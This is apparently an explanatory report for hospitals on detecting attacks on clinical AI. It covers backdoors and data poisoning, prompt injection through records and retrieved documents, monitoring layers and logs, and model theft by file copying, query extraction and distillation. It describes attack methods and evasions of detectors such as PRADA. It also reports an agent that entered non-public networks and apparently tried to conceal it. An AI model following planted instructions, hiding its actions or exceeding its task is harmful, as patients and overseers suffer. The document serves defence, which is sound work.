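Some outputs break a rule of anatomy or medicine, so a program can reject them without statistics. Abtahi and colleagues give the example of Dynasmile, orthodontic software that marks 13 points on the face and teeth in a video of a smile and produces eight measurements. If a poisoned model placed a point outside the mouth or produced an impossible combination of measurements, a simple check would catch it. Checking a language model's output against a list of dangerous drug pairs would also catch it if the model recommended ibuprofen with warfarin, as Yang and colleagues' poisoned models did.

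Such limits force an attacker to stay within what is plausible, but plausible errors can still cause serious harm. For example, a tumour measurement that is 4 mm too small may break no rule. The limits give the triage model almost no protection, because any score between 0 and 1 is possible for any patient. A similar product that also outlined the collapsed part of the lung would be easier to check, because a large outline with a low score would be contradictory.

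### Drift, bias or attack?

A hospital can distinguish many of the possible causes by when the problem began. A biased model has usually performed worse for some patients from the start. Drift follows a change in the hospital or its patients. Poisoned data can harm a model only through training, so if the model file hasn't changed since it last worked well, nobody has poisoned it since then. However, the model could have had a backdoor all along, and its trigger may only now have begun to appear.

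Two reruns can narrow down the cause of a drop in a model's flag rate. The team first runs the current model on images it scored when it was new. If the scores differ by more than rounding errors, someone has changed the model or the software around it. The team then runs the previous version on this month's images. If that version shows the same drop, the cause probably lies in the images or the patients. If only the new version shows the drop, the retraining caused it, but the team still has to find out whether the new training data were poisoned or merely different.

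Before anyone suspects an attack, the team should rule out the common causes, roughly in this order:

1. Scanner. Split the results by X-ray machine. If only the machines with a new detector show the drop, the detector is the likely cause.
2. Software. Check for renamed image types, routing faults and updates, and compare the model file's hash with the recorded one. *The impact of updated imaging software* found that some models for breast ultrasound coped well with an update to the imaging software while others did not.
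3. Population. Compare patients' ages, wards and referring clinics with those of earlier months, and check whether the disease itself has become rarer. Even the weather can matter. In New York, Noori and colleagues found that a model that predicts missed appointments performed worse during storms and heat waves.
4. Coding. Ask whether a laboratory test, a diagnostic code or the program that labels the reports has changed. *Ontology-Aware Design Patterns for Clinical AI Systems* (2026) points out that common drift tools can't separate a change in what the data mean from a purely statistical shift.

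An innocent explanation for a drop in performance has to fit the drop's date, its size and the patients it affects. If the team suspects a new detector, but the drop began three weeks before the detector arrived, or affects only women when the detector images everyone, the team should keep looking. It should also not retrain the model until it finds the cause. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends investigating the root cause before retraining, and retraining on poisoned data could reproduce the fault.

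Some failures involve no attacker but fit none of the four causes. Noori and colleagues studied patients in the Swiss unit who were within eight hours of circulatory failure. The model gave them an average risk of 0.18 if their last lactate test was under two hours old, but only 0.01 if it was more than 22 hours old. It had partly learned to treat a recent test as a sign that doctors were worried. A nurse who saw low scores for the sickest patients might have suspected sabotage, but the flaw came from how the model had learned.

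Failing to find an innocent cause for a change in a model's performance is weak evidence of an attack. Positive evidence would be a model file whose hash doesn't match any approved version, a batch of labels that one account changed without a clinical reason, or a match with an outside warning about the same pretrained network.

To test for a suspected backdoor, the team can add the suspicious mark to copies of X-rays that the model flags correctly, and remove it from copies of the ones the model missed. If adding the mark reliably turns the flag off and removing it restores the flag, the model has learned a trigger. This doesn't prove intent, because models can learn such shortcuts by accident, for instance if one clinic with mostly healthy patients stamps all its images in the same corner. If the training archive shows that the marked images came from such a clinic and their labels are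 correct, the shortcut is probably an accident. If it shows that someone added the marks after the X-rays were taken and that the same images have false labels, an attack is a much more likely explanation.

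## What should be watched when a language model reads records and uses tools?

A language model connected to patient records reads new text every time someone uses it. An attacker can therefore change its answers by planting something in that text, without altering the training data or the model's parameters. To catch this, a hospital has to monitor what the model reads and what it does.

### How a document can change an answer

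Many medical AI assistants use retrieval-augmented generation. Software converts every document into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a doctor asks a question, the software converts the question the same way, finds the documents with the closest numbers and pastes them into the prompt, the full text that the model receives. The developer's instructions, the doctor's question and the retrieved documents all arrive as text, and the model can't reliably tell which parts it should follow.

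Changing the prompt can do as much damage as poisoned training. In *Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models in Medicine* (2024), an earlier version of their poisoning study, Yang, Jin and colleagues put malicious instructions before GPT-4's normal input. The share of patients for whom the model recommended vaccines fell from 100% to 4%, and its rate of recommending dangerous drug combinations rose from 0.5% to 81%. Poisoned fine-tuning had about the same effect.

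*Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) shows how much text a clinical assistant can reach. A European university hospital built a language model into its record system, where it draws on patient data, internal and regional clinical documents, and medical literature. Over five months, 1,028 users had 14,910 conversations with it, about 100 a day. Users gave less feedback than during the pilot, so Yuksel recommends adding automated monitoring.

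Malicious text can reach an assistant like this in several ways:

- **Retrieved documents.** In retrieval poisoning, someone plants false or malicious text in the library, such as a fake guideline update with the wrong dose.
- **Imported notes.** A discharge letter from another hospital could contain a prompt injection.
- **Images.** According to *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, attackers can hide instructions in images, in a file's metadata or in invisible characters.
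- **Stored memory.** Some assistants save information from earlier conversations. A malicious instruction saved there could keep working after someone has deleted the original document.

False text may also be more persuasive in a clinical format. *Large study tests how AI large language models handle health misinformation* describes tests of nine models, which were particularly likely to repeat false claims that appeared in familiar formats such as hospital discharge notes. If a clinician signs a summary containing such a claim, the claim becomes part of the record, and the assistant may retrieve it again.

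### Poisoning a library of chest X-rays

In *How to make Medical AI Systems safer?* (August 2025), Zuo, Liu and colleagues poisoned the library of paired X-rays and reports in a system that answers questions about chest X-rays. They assumed that an attacker could not edit the library directly but could contribute to its routine updates. They planted false reports, synthetic X-rays, and pairs with contradictory images and reports.

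The table shows how LLaVA-Med-1.5, a medical model that handles images and text, performed on two public datasets. F1 combines precision (the share of the model's positive answers that are correct) with recall (the share of actual positive cases that it finds).

| Library | Accuracy, IU-Xray | F1, IU-Xray | Accuracy, MIMIC-CXR | F1, MIMIC-CXR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.5% | 58.0% | 75.8% | 88.4% |
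| Clean | 86.7% | 79.0% | 89.8% | 91.5% |
| 15% poisoned, text and images | 77.2% | 59.3% | 80.8% | 81.0% |
| 35% poisoned, text and images | 71.2% | 51.4% | 73.8% | 74.9% |

At the higher rate, F1 on IU-Xray fell by 27.66 percentage points, and the model did worse than it had with no library. In one example, it stopped reporting a consolidation in the right lung and wrote that the lungs appeared clear.

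Zuo and colleagues do not say what the 15% and 35% are percentages of. If the figures are percentages of the library, an attacker would have to plant well over a thousand items in a library of 10,000, which should be visible in a log of updates. The researchers also write that a single planted item can steer the answers, but the lowest rate they report is 15%. An attacker interested in only one rare drug might still need very few items, because the assistant reads only the handful closest to the question.

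### Where the 94.4% comes from

*Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, 2025) reports a 94.4% success rate for prompt injection in simulated clinical dialogues. The researchers wrote 12 scenarios in which a patient asks a chatbot for advice, and tested three lightweight commercial models, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-2.0-flash-lite and Claude-3-haiku. They ran each scenario on each model three times with an injection and three times without, for 216 dialogues in total.

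The injection added hidden text to the patient's request for treatment. Some injections used details of the patient's case to make a bad recommendation sound reasonable, while others cited invented studies or guidelines. The attack counted as successful if the model's next reply recommended the unsafe treatment. Models recommended it in 102 of 108 dialogues with an injection, compared with 4 of 108 without one. The GPT and Gemini models did so every time, and Claude did so in 30 of 36 dialogues. Two turns later, the bad advice was still present in 75 of the 108 dialogues with an injection.

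Some scenarios are much more dangerous than others. Of the 102 successes, 45 were recommendations of red ginseng, although Lee and colleagues rate even that as highly harmful for patients with cancer or bleeding.

In October 2025, they also tested three stronger models on a single scenario, in which the attack was meant to make the model recommend thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant patient. The attack succeeded in five of five runs on GPT-5, five of five on Gemini 2.5 Pro and four of five on Claude 4.5 Sonnet. These results are worrying, but five successes in five runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 55%, and other scenarios might have gone differently.

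Both experiments changed the user's own message and put nothing in a patient's record. The second simulated malicious code in the user's browser. An attacker with that much access might be able to alter the answer on the screen without manipulating the model.

Instructions hidden in records may work less often than instructions in the user's request. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) tested medical agents (language models that can use tools) built on GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Injections in the user's request generally succeeded more often than injections in the material that tools returned. Attempts to make the agents disclose unnecessary personal information were among the least successful. All three developers have since released newer models, for which there seem to be no published results on medical prompt injection.

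In *MPIB*, Lee, Jang and Choi (2026) tested 13 older open-weight models to measure how much harm prompt injections cause. Their 9,697 test cases include 644 with an injection in the user's question and 582 with one in the retrieved text. They rated the harm in each answer from 0 to 4. Failures were more often moderate and less often severe when the injection was in the retrieved text than when it was in the question. Every retrieved-text case already included a poisoned document, so the benchmark doesn't show how often a real search would retrieve one.

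Lee, Jang and Choi also found that lowering the overall success rate of attacks did not always lower the rate of severe harm. A hospital that counts only blocked attacks could therefore conclude that a filter is working while the most dangerous answers still get through.

### Four layers and their logs

*Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* (Goh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting several independent layers of checks around a language model, so that one failure doesn't compromise the whole system. It recommends keeping audit logs, setting alerts for suspicious use and recording every blocked request, but it doesn't specify what each layer should log. The third column below suggests what each layer could log.

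| Layer | Check | What the hospital could log | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and rate limits | Who is asking, and how often? | Account, workstation, patient, time, number of requests | An attacker using a real account |
| Input screening | Does the question or any outside text match a known attack? | Document, version, source, matching rule | New wording, or false facts without instructions |
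| Tool authorisation | Is this action within the assistant's task? | Tool, patient, requested action, whether it went ahead | Bad advice that needs no tool |
| Human approval | Does a clinician accept this high-impact change? | Proposed change, clinician, edits, decision, time taken | Bad advice that the clinician accepts |

After these checks, a final filter screens the answer for harmful or sensitive content before the user sees it. Goh and colleagues call the framework conceptual and say it still needs validation in real hospitals.

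One of their examples is an assistant that drafts discharge instructions and prepares medication changes. Suppose it reads an imported letter with a hidden instruction to email the patient's record to an outside address. The first layer detects only an ordinary request from a doctor on the ward. If input screening misses the instruction, the model may try to send the email, but the third layer blocks it because writing discharge instructions doesn't require email. The log then contains the blocked email, which is a strong sign of an attack, and the name of the letter the model had just read.

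If the hidden instruction is instead to leave out the patient's penicillin allergy, the assistant uses only its normal tools, so the third layer has nothing to block. The clinician would have to notice the omission in an otherwise good draft.

Identity logs are less precise in hospitals than in most offices. In an interview with Zorz (2026), *If you can't patch a medical device, change everything around it*, Davy Preuveneers of KU Leuven explains that ward workstations may stay logged in for a whole shift. The log of an odd request may therefore show which workstation was used but not who used it. Hospitals also allow "break-glass" access, which lets clinicians open a record in an emergency, with the audit done afterwards.

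Human approval also offers less protection than it seems. In *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*, Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues (2026) had 225 physicians make decisions on anonymised neurocritical-care cases with help from a model. The researchers sometimes secretly instructed the model to steer physicians towards harmful choices, which raised the rate of harmful decisions from 2% to 49%. Experience gave no clear protection. Of the 190 physicians who made at least one harmful decision under this condition, 141 reported nothing unusual about the AI. Only two physicians suspected systematic steering or manipulation.

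Those physicians were talking with a persuasive model, which is different from approving a single medication change. Still, the result means a long list of approvals is poor evidence that the assistant is safe. A hospital could learn more by planting errors in practice cases and counting how many its clinicians catch.

### Signals worth an alert

A new or recently edited document that appears in many answers deserves a check. Zuo and colleagues designed synthetic X-rays to match many different questions, so that the system would retrieve them as often as possible. Suppose a library has 10,000 documents and the assistant retrieves five for each of 100 questions a day. The average document then comes up once every 20 days, so a week-old document that appears in 30 answers a day would stand out. It could be a new influenza guideline in January, but that guideline shouldn't also come up for questions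 about hip fractures and contact lenses.

There is almost no legitimate reason for a clinical note to contain instructions addressed to an AI, and instructions that a person can't see are even more suspicious. The hospital can compare the text that the software extracts from a letter with the text visible on the page, and send the letter to an analyst if a whole sentence appears only in the extracted text.

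Tool calls outside the assistant's task are another strong signal, although they can occur without an attacker. *Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a meeting bot that joined a physicians' discussion in Ontario in 2024 through a recurring calendar invitation. The bot transcribed information about seven patients and emailed a summary to all 65 people on the invitation, some of whom had left the hospital. Bettelheim also reports, citing the Cloud Security Alliance, that an OpenAI agent researching health spending entered non-public parts of an Australian government network this summer and appeared to try to conceal what it had done. Agents should therefore have no permission to change their own logs.

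Both incidents happened outside a laboratory and are evidence that agents can act outside their task. Neither account mentions prompt injection, so they are not evidence that someone has attacked a hospital's assistant through its records.

A hospital also can't log tools it doesn't know about. In a survey conducted for Imprivata, a security vendor, 72% of 250 health security and AI officials said AI tools or agents were going into use without formal IT approval.

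When one account repeatedly sends blocked requests with slightly different wording, someone may be testing the filter, or a pharmacist may be trying to get an answer to a legitimate question about overdoses. If several clinicians trigger the same block after opening the same patient's record, something in the record is probably causing it. Security staff should therefore group blocked requests by document and patient as well as by user.

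When a document looks suspicious, the team can run the same question ten times with it and ten times without it, on a test system with no access to live records. Repeats are needed because a language model's answers vary. If the dangerous advice appears nine times with the document and never without it, the document is almost certainly the cause. If the advice appears equally often either way, the team should check the stored memory and the developer's instructions, and then the model itself. Goh and colleagues warn that people can mistake a fault planted before deployment for an attack on the model in use.

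### Where pattern screening fails

Input screening usually looks for phrases and structures from known attacks. It will catch a crude instruction to ignore all previous rules, but an attacker can reword the instruction, translate it or put it in an image. Goh and colleagues give the example of replacing some letters in a question with Cyrillic letters that look the same. Removing invisible characters, converting lookalike letters and extracting text from images before screening would stop some of these tricks.

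Clinical language also makes screening harder because it is full of commands. "Disregard the previous dosing instructions" could plausibly appear in a real discharge letter. If a hospital imports 2,000 documents a day and the filter wrongly flags 1% of them, someone has to check 20 harmless documents every day, perhaps for years before a real attack. A filter that looks for suspicious commands would also miss a fake guideline that only states the wrong dose.

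A hospital can measure these weaknesses on its own documents. It could take 200 old letters, hide a harmless instruction in half of them, such as to end the summary with a particular word, and vary the instruction's wording and position. The results would show how many instructions the filter misses, how many the model follows and how many ordinary letters the filter flags. They would not show how well the filter catches tricks the testers hadn't thought of.

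Asking another language model to find manipulated answers may not help much. When Yang and colleagues asked GPT-4 to tell malicious answers from clean ones, its accuracy was below 1%, which is far worse than guessing if the test was a simple choice between the two. The figure needs more explanation than they give. Newer models might do better.

### Checking answers against a knowledge graph

Alber and colleagues built a filter alongside their poisoning experiment that checks what a model writes, so it doesn't need to recognise the attack. The filter uses a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of medical concepts and the relationships between them. Such a graph might link ibuprofen to warfarin with the relationship "increases bleeding risk".

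Such a filter generally extracts the medical claims from an answer, converts each into two concepts and a relationship, and searches the graph for a match. It flags any claim without one. The graph is separate from the model, so poisoning the model's training data or its library doesn't affect the check. *Data poisoning a threat to medical LLMs* also describes this independence as the main advantage.

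Artsi and colleagues report that the filter had a recall of 91.9%, a precision of 81.3% and an F1 score of 85.7%. It caught about 92 of every 100 harmful passages, and roughly four out of five flags were correct. The three figures are slightly inconsistent, because F1 is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), where *P* is precision and *R* is recall, so the stated recall and F1 imply a precision of about 80%. The difference is too small to matter in practice.

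A bigger problem is that most flags would be false if harmful passages were rare, as with the detectors for poisoned images. Artsi and colleagues don't specify what share of the test passages were harmful, but if half were, the filter wrongly flagged about 23% of the harmless ones. At that rate, a hospital where the assistant gives 100 answers a day and only one in 1,000 is harmful would get about 23 false alarms a day and one correct one roughly every 11 days. An alert for every flag would be useless under these assumptions. The filter might work better if its flags prompted clinicians to check a source, or if the hospital tracked the number of flags over time, since a sudden rise on one subject could point to a poisoned document.

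A knowledge graph also contains general medical knowledge, not facts about a particular patient. Checking a draft against it could catch a claim that thalidomide is safe in pregnancy, but not a false statement that this patient has no allergies. To catch that, the software would have to compare the draft with the allergy list in the patient's record. The software also flags correct claims about new treatments until someone updates the graph.

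### What to keep, and for how long

To investigate an attack, a team needs to know what the model read. Saving every prompt would record this, but it would also copy a large part of the patient records into the log. Staff at the security operations centre, which may be an outside company, might then have access to diagnoses they would never otherwise see, and a thief who broke into the log would get them all at once.

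Prompts also matter for privacy investigations. ICT&health's *Hospital blocks AI tool over patient data concerns* (2026) describes a US healthcare organisation that blocked a clinical decision tool after finding that a physician had entered details from over 100 patients' records. Without some record of what people enter, a hospital would struggle to tell which patients such an incident affected.

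A reasonable compromise is to log which documents the model read instead of copying their text. Each answer's entry would contain the account, the time, the tool calls, and the identity and version of every document. If the record system keeps old versions, an authorised investigator can rebuild most of the prompt. The hospital would still have to save the user's question, any stored memory and any web page that might change, preferably encrypted and for a limited time. It could keep the full text for longer when a layer blocks a request or a clinician reports a problem.

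The main drawback of this approach is that the hospital may be unable to reconstruct every conversation if it deletes the questions before anyone notices an attack. The remaining log could still show which patients' answers drew on a poisoned document, so the hospital could review those patients' care.

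## Which signals would show that a model is being stolen?

A stolen model keeps working, so checks on its answers won't reveal the theft. Copying the model's file (exfiltration) leaves traces in storage and network logs. An attacker can also collect enough of the model's answers to train a substitute (extraction), which usually leaves traces in the record of who sent which queries to the model.

### What a thief gains

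Someone who steals a commercial model avoids the cost of collecting and labelling images. A hospital's own triage model is a less attractive target because anyone can train a rough equivalent on public chest X-ray collections.

The main danger to patients is that a thief can test attacks on the copy. Someone who wants the triage model to give a particular X-ray a low score can try thousands of tiny pixel changes on their own computer and send the hospital only the version that works. The hospital's log then shows one ordinary query. An approximate copy may be enough. *Adversarially-Aware Architecture Design for Robust Medical AI Systems* (Gerhart and Iyangar, 2025) cites research in which images that fooled a substitute model also fooled the original, although it doesn't test this on a clinical model.

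A copy can also reveal information about the patients whose records trained the model. Models tend to give more confident scores to examples they were trained on, and a membership inference attack uses this to guess whether a person's record was in the training data. Suppose the triage model gives very confident scores to 60% of its training images and 40% of other images. A very confident score then multiplies the odds that an image was in the training set by 1.5, which would raise a thief's initial estimate of 10% to only about 14%. The attack works better on unusual patients, whose records a model is more likely to memorise. A thief who has the model file can run the attack as often as they like without appearing in any log. Membership alone can be sensitive, for instance if everyone in the training set attended an HIV clinic.

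Language models can leak much more than a triage model that outputs one number. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Carlini and colleagues recovered over 600 passages of training text from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, some with people's names and contact details. A drafting tool that a hospital has fine-tuned on its own notes could leak text in the same way, so its theft would be a more serious privacy risk.

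### Copying the file

Security teams often look for data theft by watching for large transfers out of the network. How well this works depends on the model's size, which is the number of parameters multiplied by the bytes per parameter. A language model with 70 billion 16-bit (two-byte) parameters takes up 140 gigabytes, while an imaging network with 8 million 32-bit (four-byte) parameters takes up 32 megabytes.

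| File | Size | Time to send at 1 gigabit per second |
|---|---|---|
| Language model, 70 billion parameters, 16 bits | 140 GB | 19 minutes |
| The same model compressed to 4 bits | 35 GB | 5 minutes |
| CT study, 300 uncompressed slices | 157 MB | 1.3 seconds |
| Adapter for the language model, 33 million parameters, 16 bits | 66 MB | 0.5 seconds |
| Imaging network, 8 million parameters, 32 bits | 32 MB | 0.3 seconds |

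An alarm at 10 gigabytes a day would catch the 140-gigabyte file unless the thief spread the transfer over two weeks. It would miss the imaging network, which is about the size of two uncompressed chest X-rays, and hospitals send each other images all day. It could also miss the theft of a large language model adapted from a public one, because the thief could download the public part and steal only the adapter.

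The destination of a network transfer is more informative than its size. The triage server normally exchanges data with the image archive and the reading list, so a connection to an unfamiliar internet address is suspicious even if it carries only 32 megabytes. The training machine is harder to monitor because data scientists use it to download neural networks and software, but it should rarely upload anything. Monitoring network traffic won't detect someone copying the model file to a USB stick.

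The hospital can also log every time an account opens the model file. Goh and colleagues recommend access controls, secure storage and audit logs for a model's parameters, source code and configuration. The only accounts that need the triage model's file are the server's own, the one that installs new versions, and those of the backup program and the tool that checks hashes, so an alert for any other account would rarely go off. The server normally reads the file only when it restarts, so a read by its account at any other time also needs an explanation.

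Backups need the same protection, since each one contains a complete copy of the model and different administrators may control them. The most useful alert is for a restore to a machine that has never run the model. Data scientists may also have old versions on their laptops. The hospital can find these by searching for the recorded hashes, but the search will miss compressed or encrypted copies.

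Another inexpensive measure is to put a decoy, a worthless file with an attractive name such as "triage_final", next to the real models. Nobody has a legitimate reason to open it, so almost any access other than by the backup program or the virus scanner deserves investigation.

### How many queries does a copy take?

Extraction requires queries but not access to the model file. The number of queries ranges from a few dozen to many millions, depending on the model and what the thief already has.

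Some of the simplest clinical models are extremely easy to copy. Suppose a logistic regression model predicts deterioration from 20 measurements and returns a probability *p*. Its formula is

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*₂₀*x*₂₀

where each *x* is a measurement and each *w* its weight. There are 21 unknown numbers, so 21 suitably chosen queries are enough to calculate all of them exactly. Rounding the probability to a whole percentage would force the thief to send more. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), Tramèr and colleagues copied simple models on Amazon's and BigML's cloud services with between 650 and about 4,000 queries. No alarm for high volume would notice 21 extra queries, but a hospital could notice that the patients were invented.

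At the other extreme, the thief has no real images and generates artificial ones. *Efficient Data-Free Model Stealing with Label Diversity* (2024) used 20 million queries, a common number in such research, to copy a classifier of small photographs, though queries beyond 10 million improved the copy only slightly. The triage model scores 1,000 X-rays a week, so 20 million queries would equal almost 400 years of normal use.

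A thief with real medical images needs far fewer queries. In *Assessing Risk of Stealing Proprietary Models for Medical Imaging Tasks*, Raj, Swaika and colleagues (2025) used a limited number of queries to copy models that detect gallbladder cancer and COVID-19. They did this without using the original training data, relying on images from another source. They also trained the substitute on further images that they never sent to the original model, so the query log shows only some of the images used to train the copy.

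*Medical Multimodal Model Stealing Attacks via Adversarial Domain Alignment* (2025) describes an attack on models that write radiology reports. The attack started from ordinary photographs instead of medical images, and used a second language model to rewrite the answers so that the copy had more varied text to train on. The copy scored higher than the original on two measures of text quality, but these measures compare wording, so a report could score well and still contain a dangerous error.

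These experiments don't show how many queries the hospital can safely allow, because a thief who only wants to rehearse an attack may accept a much worse copy than a competitor who wants to sell it.

### What extraction looks like in a hospital

A sudden rise in the number of images submitted is the easiest sign to detect. A thief could avoid causing one by adding only 50 images a week to the usual 1,000, which would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. At that rate, collecting 10,000 answers would take almost four years. The hospital retrains the model every three months, so the answers would come from about 16 different versions.

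The images themselves may be unusual. A thief learns most from borderline cases, so an account might send an oddly high share of images that score close to the flagging threshold. It might also send images of rare conditions, of feet instead of chests, or with artificial noise. Artificial images may lack normal header data, such as the X-ray machine's serial number.

Hospitals have a better check than most AI companies because almost every genuine X-ray has a patient and an order from a clinician. Software can compare the triage model's queries with the orders in the radiology system every night. If the model scored 1,050 images and the department took 1,000, someone should investigate the other 50. This comparison would expose slow theft that a volume alarm misses. It would also work for the deterioration model if the software checked that each set of measurements belonged to a real patient.

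The check fails if the thief sends no extra queries. Someone who can read both the archive and the reading list can collect 52,000 real X-rays with their scores in a year, which may be plenty to train a substitute. The sign of this theft would be a bulk export of scores, so the hospital has to log access to the model's stored results as well as to the model.

### PRADA, an early detector

The best-known early attempt to detect extraction automatically is PRADA, which Juuti and colleagues published in 2019. At the time, thieves in experiments typically started with a few real images and made many more by changing each one slightly. PRADA looks for the unnatural spacing that this produces. For each account, it works as follows:

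1. Group the account's images by the answer the model gave.
2. When a new image arrives, measure its distance to the most similar earlier image in the same group, and record that distance.
3. Keep the new image for later comparisons only if it is far enough from the earlier ones, so that the collection stays small.
4. Once there are more than 100 distances, discard extreme values and calculate the Shapiro–Wilk statistic *W*, which is close to 1 if the distances follow a bell curve.
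5. Raise an alarm if *W* falls below a limit chosen from normal use.

Distances between unrelated natural images tend to follow a bell curve. If a thief changes every image by the same small amount, many distances are almost identical, which produces a spike and lowers *W*. PRADA detected all the attacks that Juuti and colleagues tried, with no false alarms.

The 2019 PRADA paper acknowledged that a thief could add dummy queries to make the distances between queries look normal, but would then have to send more queries. Knockoff Nets, also from 2019, avoided the problem by querying models with ordinary photographs, whose spacing gives PRADA little to detect. PRADA also keeps a separate history for each account, so a thief with 1,000 accounts could send 100 images from each without any account reaching the minimum for a test.

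Ordinary care could cause false alarms too. An intensive-care patient may have an X-ray every morning, and that patient's images are much more similar to each other than to other patients' X-rays. A batch with many such patients would have a cluster of short distances, much like a batch of queries from an attack.

Later detectors replaced the bell-curve test with other comparisons. SEAT (2021), for example, trains a network to recognise altered versions of the same image and counts how many of these each account sends. It would still need to allow for daily X-rays of the same patient. AI companies have since moved towards looking for patterns across many accounts.

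### Thefts from AI companies

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini et al., 2024) was an early demonstration that an attacker could recover exact parameters from commercial language models. The last layer of such a model turns *h* internal numbers into a score for every token in its vocabulary, so the lists of scores can vary in only *h* independent directions, however many prompts one sends. The researchers collected more than *h* lists, stacked them in a matrix and counted its non-negligible singular values to find *h*. The same matrix gave them the last layer, apart from an unknown change of coordinates.

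They recovered this layer from two small OpenAI models for under $20. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, they found *h* and estimated that recovering the whole layer would cost less than $2,000. One layer is far from a working copy of the model. OpenAI and Google changed their services in response to the attack. The attack repeatedly used an option for adjusting the scores of chosen tokens, so heavy use of a rarely needed option can also be a warning sign.

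The larger thefts are attempts to copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. This is legitimate when the owner agrees. OpenAI has complained of unauthorised distillation since early 2025. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese AI companies of collecting over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which could easily be normal use. Anthropic recognised the campaigns by their repetitive prompts, narrow subjects, synchronised timing and shared payment methods. A prompt that could look harmless by itself became suspicious when tens of thousands of variations came from hundreds of accounts.

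In a campaign against OpenAI, the traffic per account was even lower. CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) reports that the company saw 16,000 similar prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, an average of four each. OpenAI noticed the first activity on 1 July and had fully stopped the operation by 28 July, when its count of suspicious users had reached 15,000. A typical account would never have sent enough queries for PRADA to run its test.

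Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a campaign that peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day, and a laboratory that sent over 12,000 requests, each trying a different way to extract the model's reasoning, before using the successful ones in a larger attack. A burst of strange requests may therefore be an early warning. Another company bought transcripts from intermediaries who had logged their own customers' conversations. Those customers were using the model normally, so their queries showed no sign of theft. A hospital faces a similar risk from any supplier whose software runs between the model and its users.

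Unlike the medical experiments, these attacks targeted working services, but the companies reported them as attempts to copy general language models. Outsiders also can't easily check who was responsible. CyberScoop notes that OpenAI published no technical evidence for linking part of its case to Moonshot AI. A hospital can use the warning signs even if the attribution is wrong.

In September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of similar campaigns. Their joint advisory (2026) recommends watching for new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage and for subscriptions with far more traffic than one customer should need. It also advises companies to compare activity across providers, because thieves spread their queries over several services. The agencies suggest subtly altering the answers sent to suspected thieves. A hospital should never do this with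 a clinical model, because the suspicious query might concern a real patient. It could instead block the account visibly and let a radiologist read the images without the model.

Banning accounts has limited effect when thieves can easily open new ones. Just Security reports that when Anthropic banned accounts, others replaced them within hours. A hospital has an advantage because it issues its own staff accounts, so a stranger can't register for one. A vendor that sells the same model to hundreds of clinics is closer to the AI companies' position.

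AI companies have also reduced how much useful material each answer contains. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new defences cut the amount of data thieves collected by 90 to 99 percent. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026) reports that, in the company's own tests, a copy trained on its model's full reasoning scored 80.4% on a programming benchmark, while one trained on summaries scored 71.8%, which was worse but still useful. A hospital could similarly return "urgent" or "not urgent" instead of a score with six decimal places. This would slow a thief down, but the hospital would have to store the scores separately to keep using them to monitor drift.

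### Research jobs that look like theft

*Issue Brief Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, warns that theft is difficult to detect because the methods used to extract a model's reasoning also have harmless uses. In a hospital, research and maintenance would probably cause the most false alarms. A doctoral student might run 20,000 archived X-rays through the triage model overnight. The hospital's own test of a new version on 10,000 archived images also looks like extraction, and so does a search for backdoors using altered copies of images.

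Suppose a hospital runs 50 large batch jobs a year and suffers one attempted extraction in 20 years. An alarm that reacts to every large batch would go off falsely 1,000 times for each real attempt, and staff would soon learn to ignore it.

The simplest remedy is to register batch jobs in advance. Each entry would name the person responsible, the account, the machine, the dates, the set of images and the destination for the results. Software could then ignore jobs that match their entries and raise an alarm if a job sends 60,000 images instead of the registered 20,000 or runs a week past its end date. Research jobs should also have their own accounts so they don't distort the normal pattern of clinical use. Ordinary rate limits can stop an unregistered batch before it collects many results.

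A registered job can still help someone steal the model. The student's project produces 20,000 images paired with the model's scores, which is what a thief needs to train a substitute. The hospital should protect that folder as carefully as the model file and delete the scores when the project no longer needs them.

Even a very accurate detector would need this kind of context. According to 许, Anthropic's classifier wrongly flags fewer than 0.1% of requests. At 0.1%, the triage model's 1,000 weekly X-rays would produce about one false alarm a week, which is manageable if an analyst can quickly match the image to an order. A hospital's own detector would probably have a higher rate, because the hospital has far fewer real attacks to learn from.

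### Proving theft afterwards

If the hospital misses the theft, it may still be able to show later that a suspicious product is a copy. To make this possible, the owner trains a secret behaviour, called a watermark, into the model. For example, the data scientists could create 100 abstract patterns, randomly label each one "urgent" or "not urgent", and include them in training. An unrelated model would match about 50 of the labels, with a standard deviation of five. A model that matched 95 would almost certainly be a copy.

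This kind of watermark is technically a harmless backdoor. The patterns must look nothing like an X-ray, so that no patient's image can trigger the behaviour. The people who test the model for real backdoors also need to know about the watermark. It works best against someone who copied the model file. A thief who rebuilt the model from its answers to normal X-rays never sent the patterns, so the rebuilt model may not have learned to respond to them. To make watermarks more likely to survive extraction, researchers have tied them to the features the model uses for its normal task.

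A fingerprint requires no change to the model. The owner finds images on which the model makes unusual mistakes and checks whether the suspicious product makes the same ones. Suppose independent models share 20 of 100 such mistakes on average, and the suspicious product shares 70. Chance can't plausibly explain the difference, but a common origin might, since two models built from the same downloaded network could inherit some of the same weaknesses. The owner should therefore also test models that were built from that network and are known not to be stolen.

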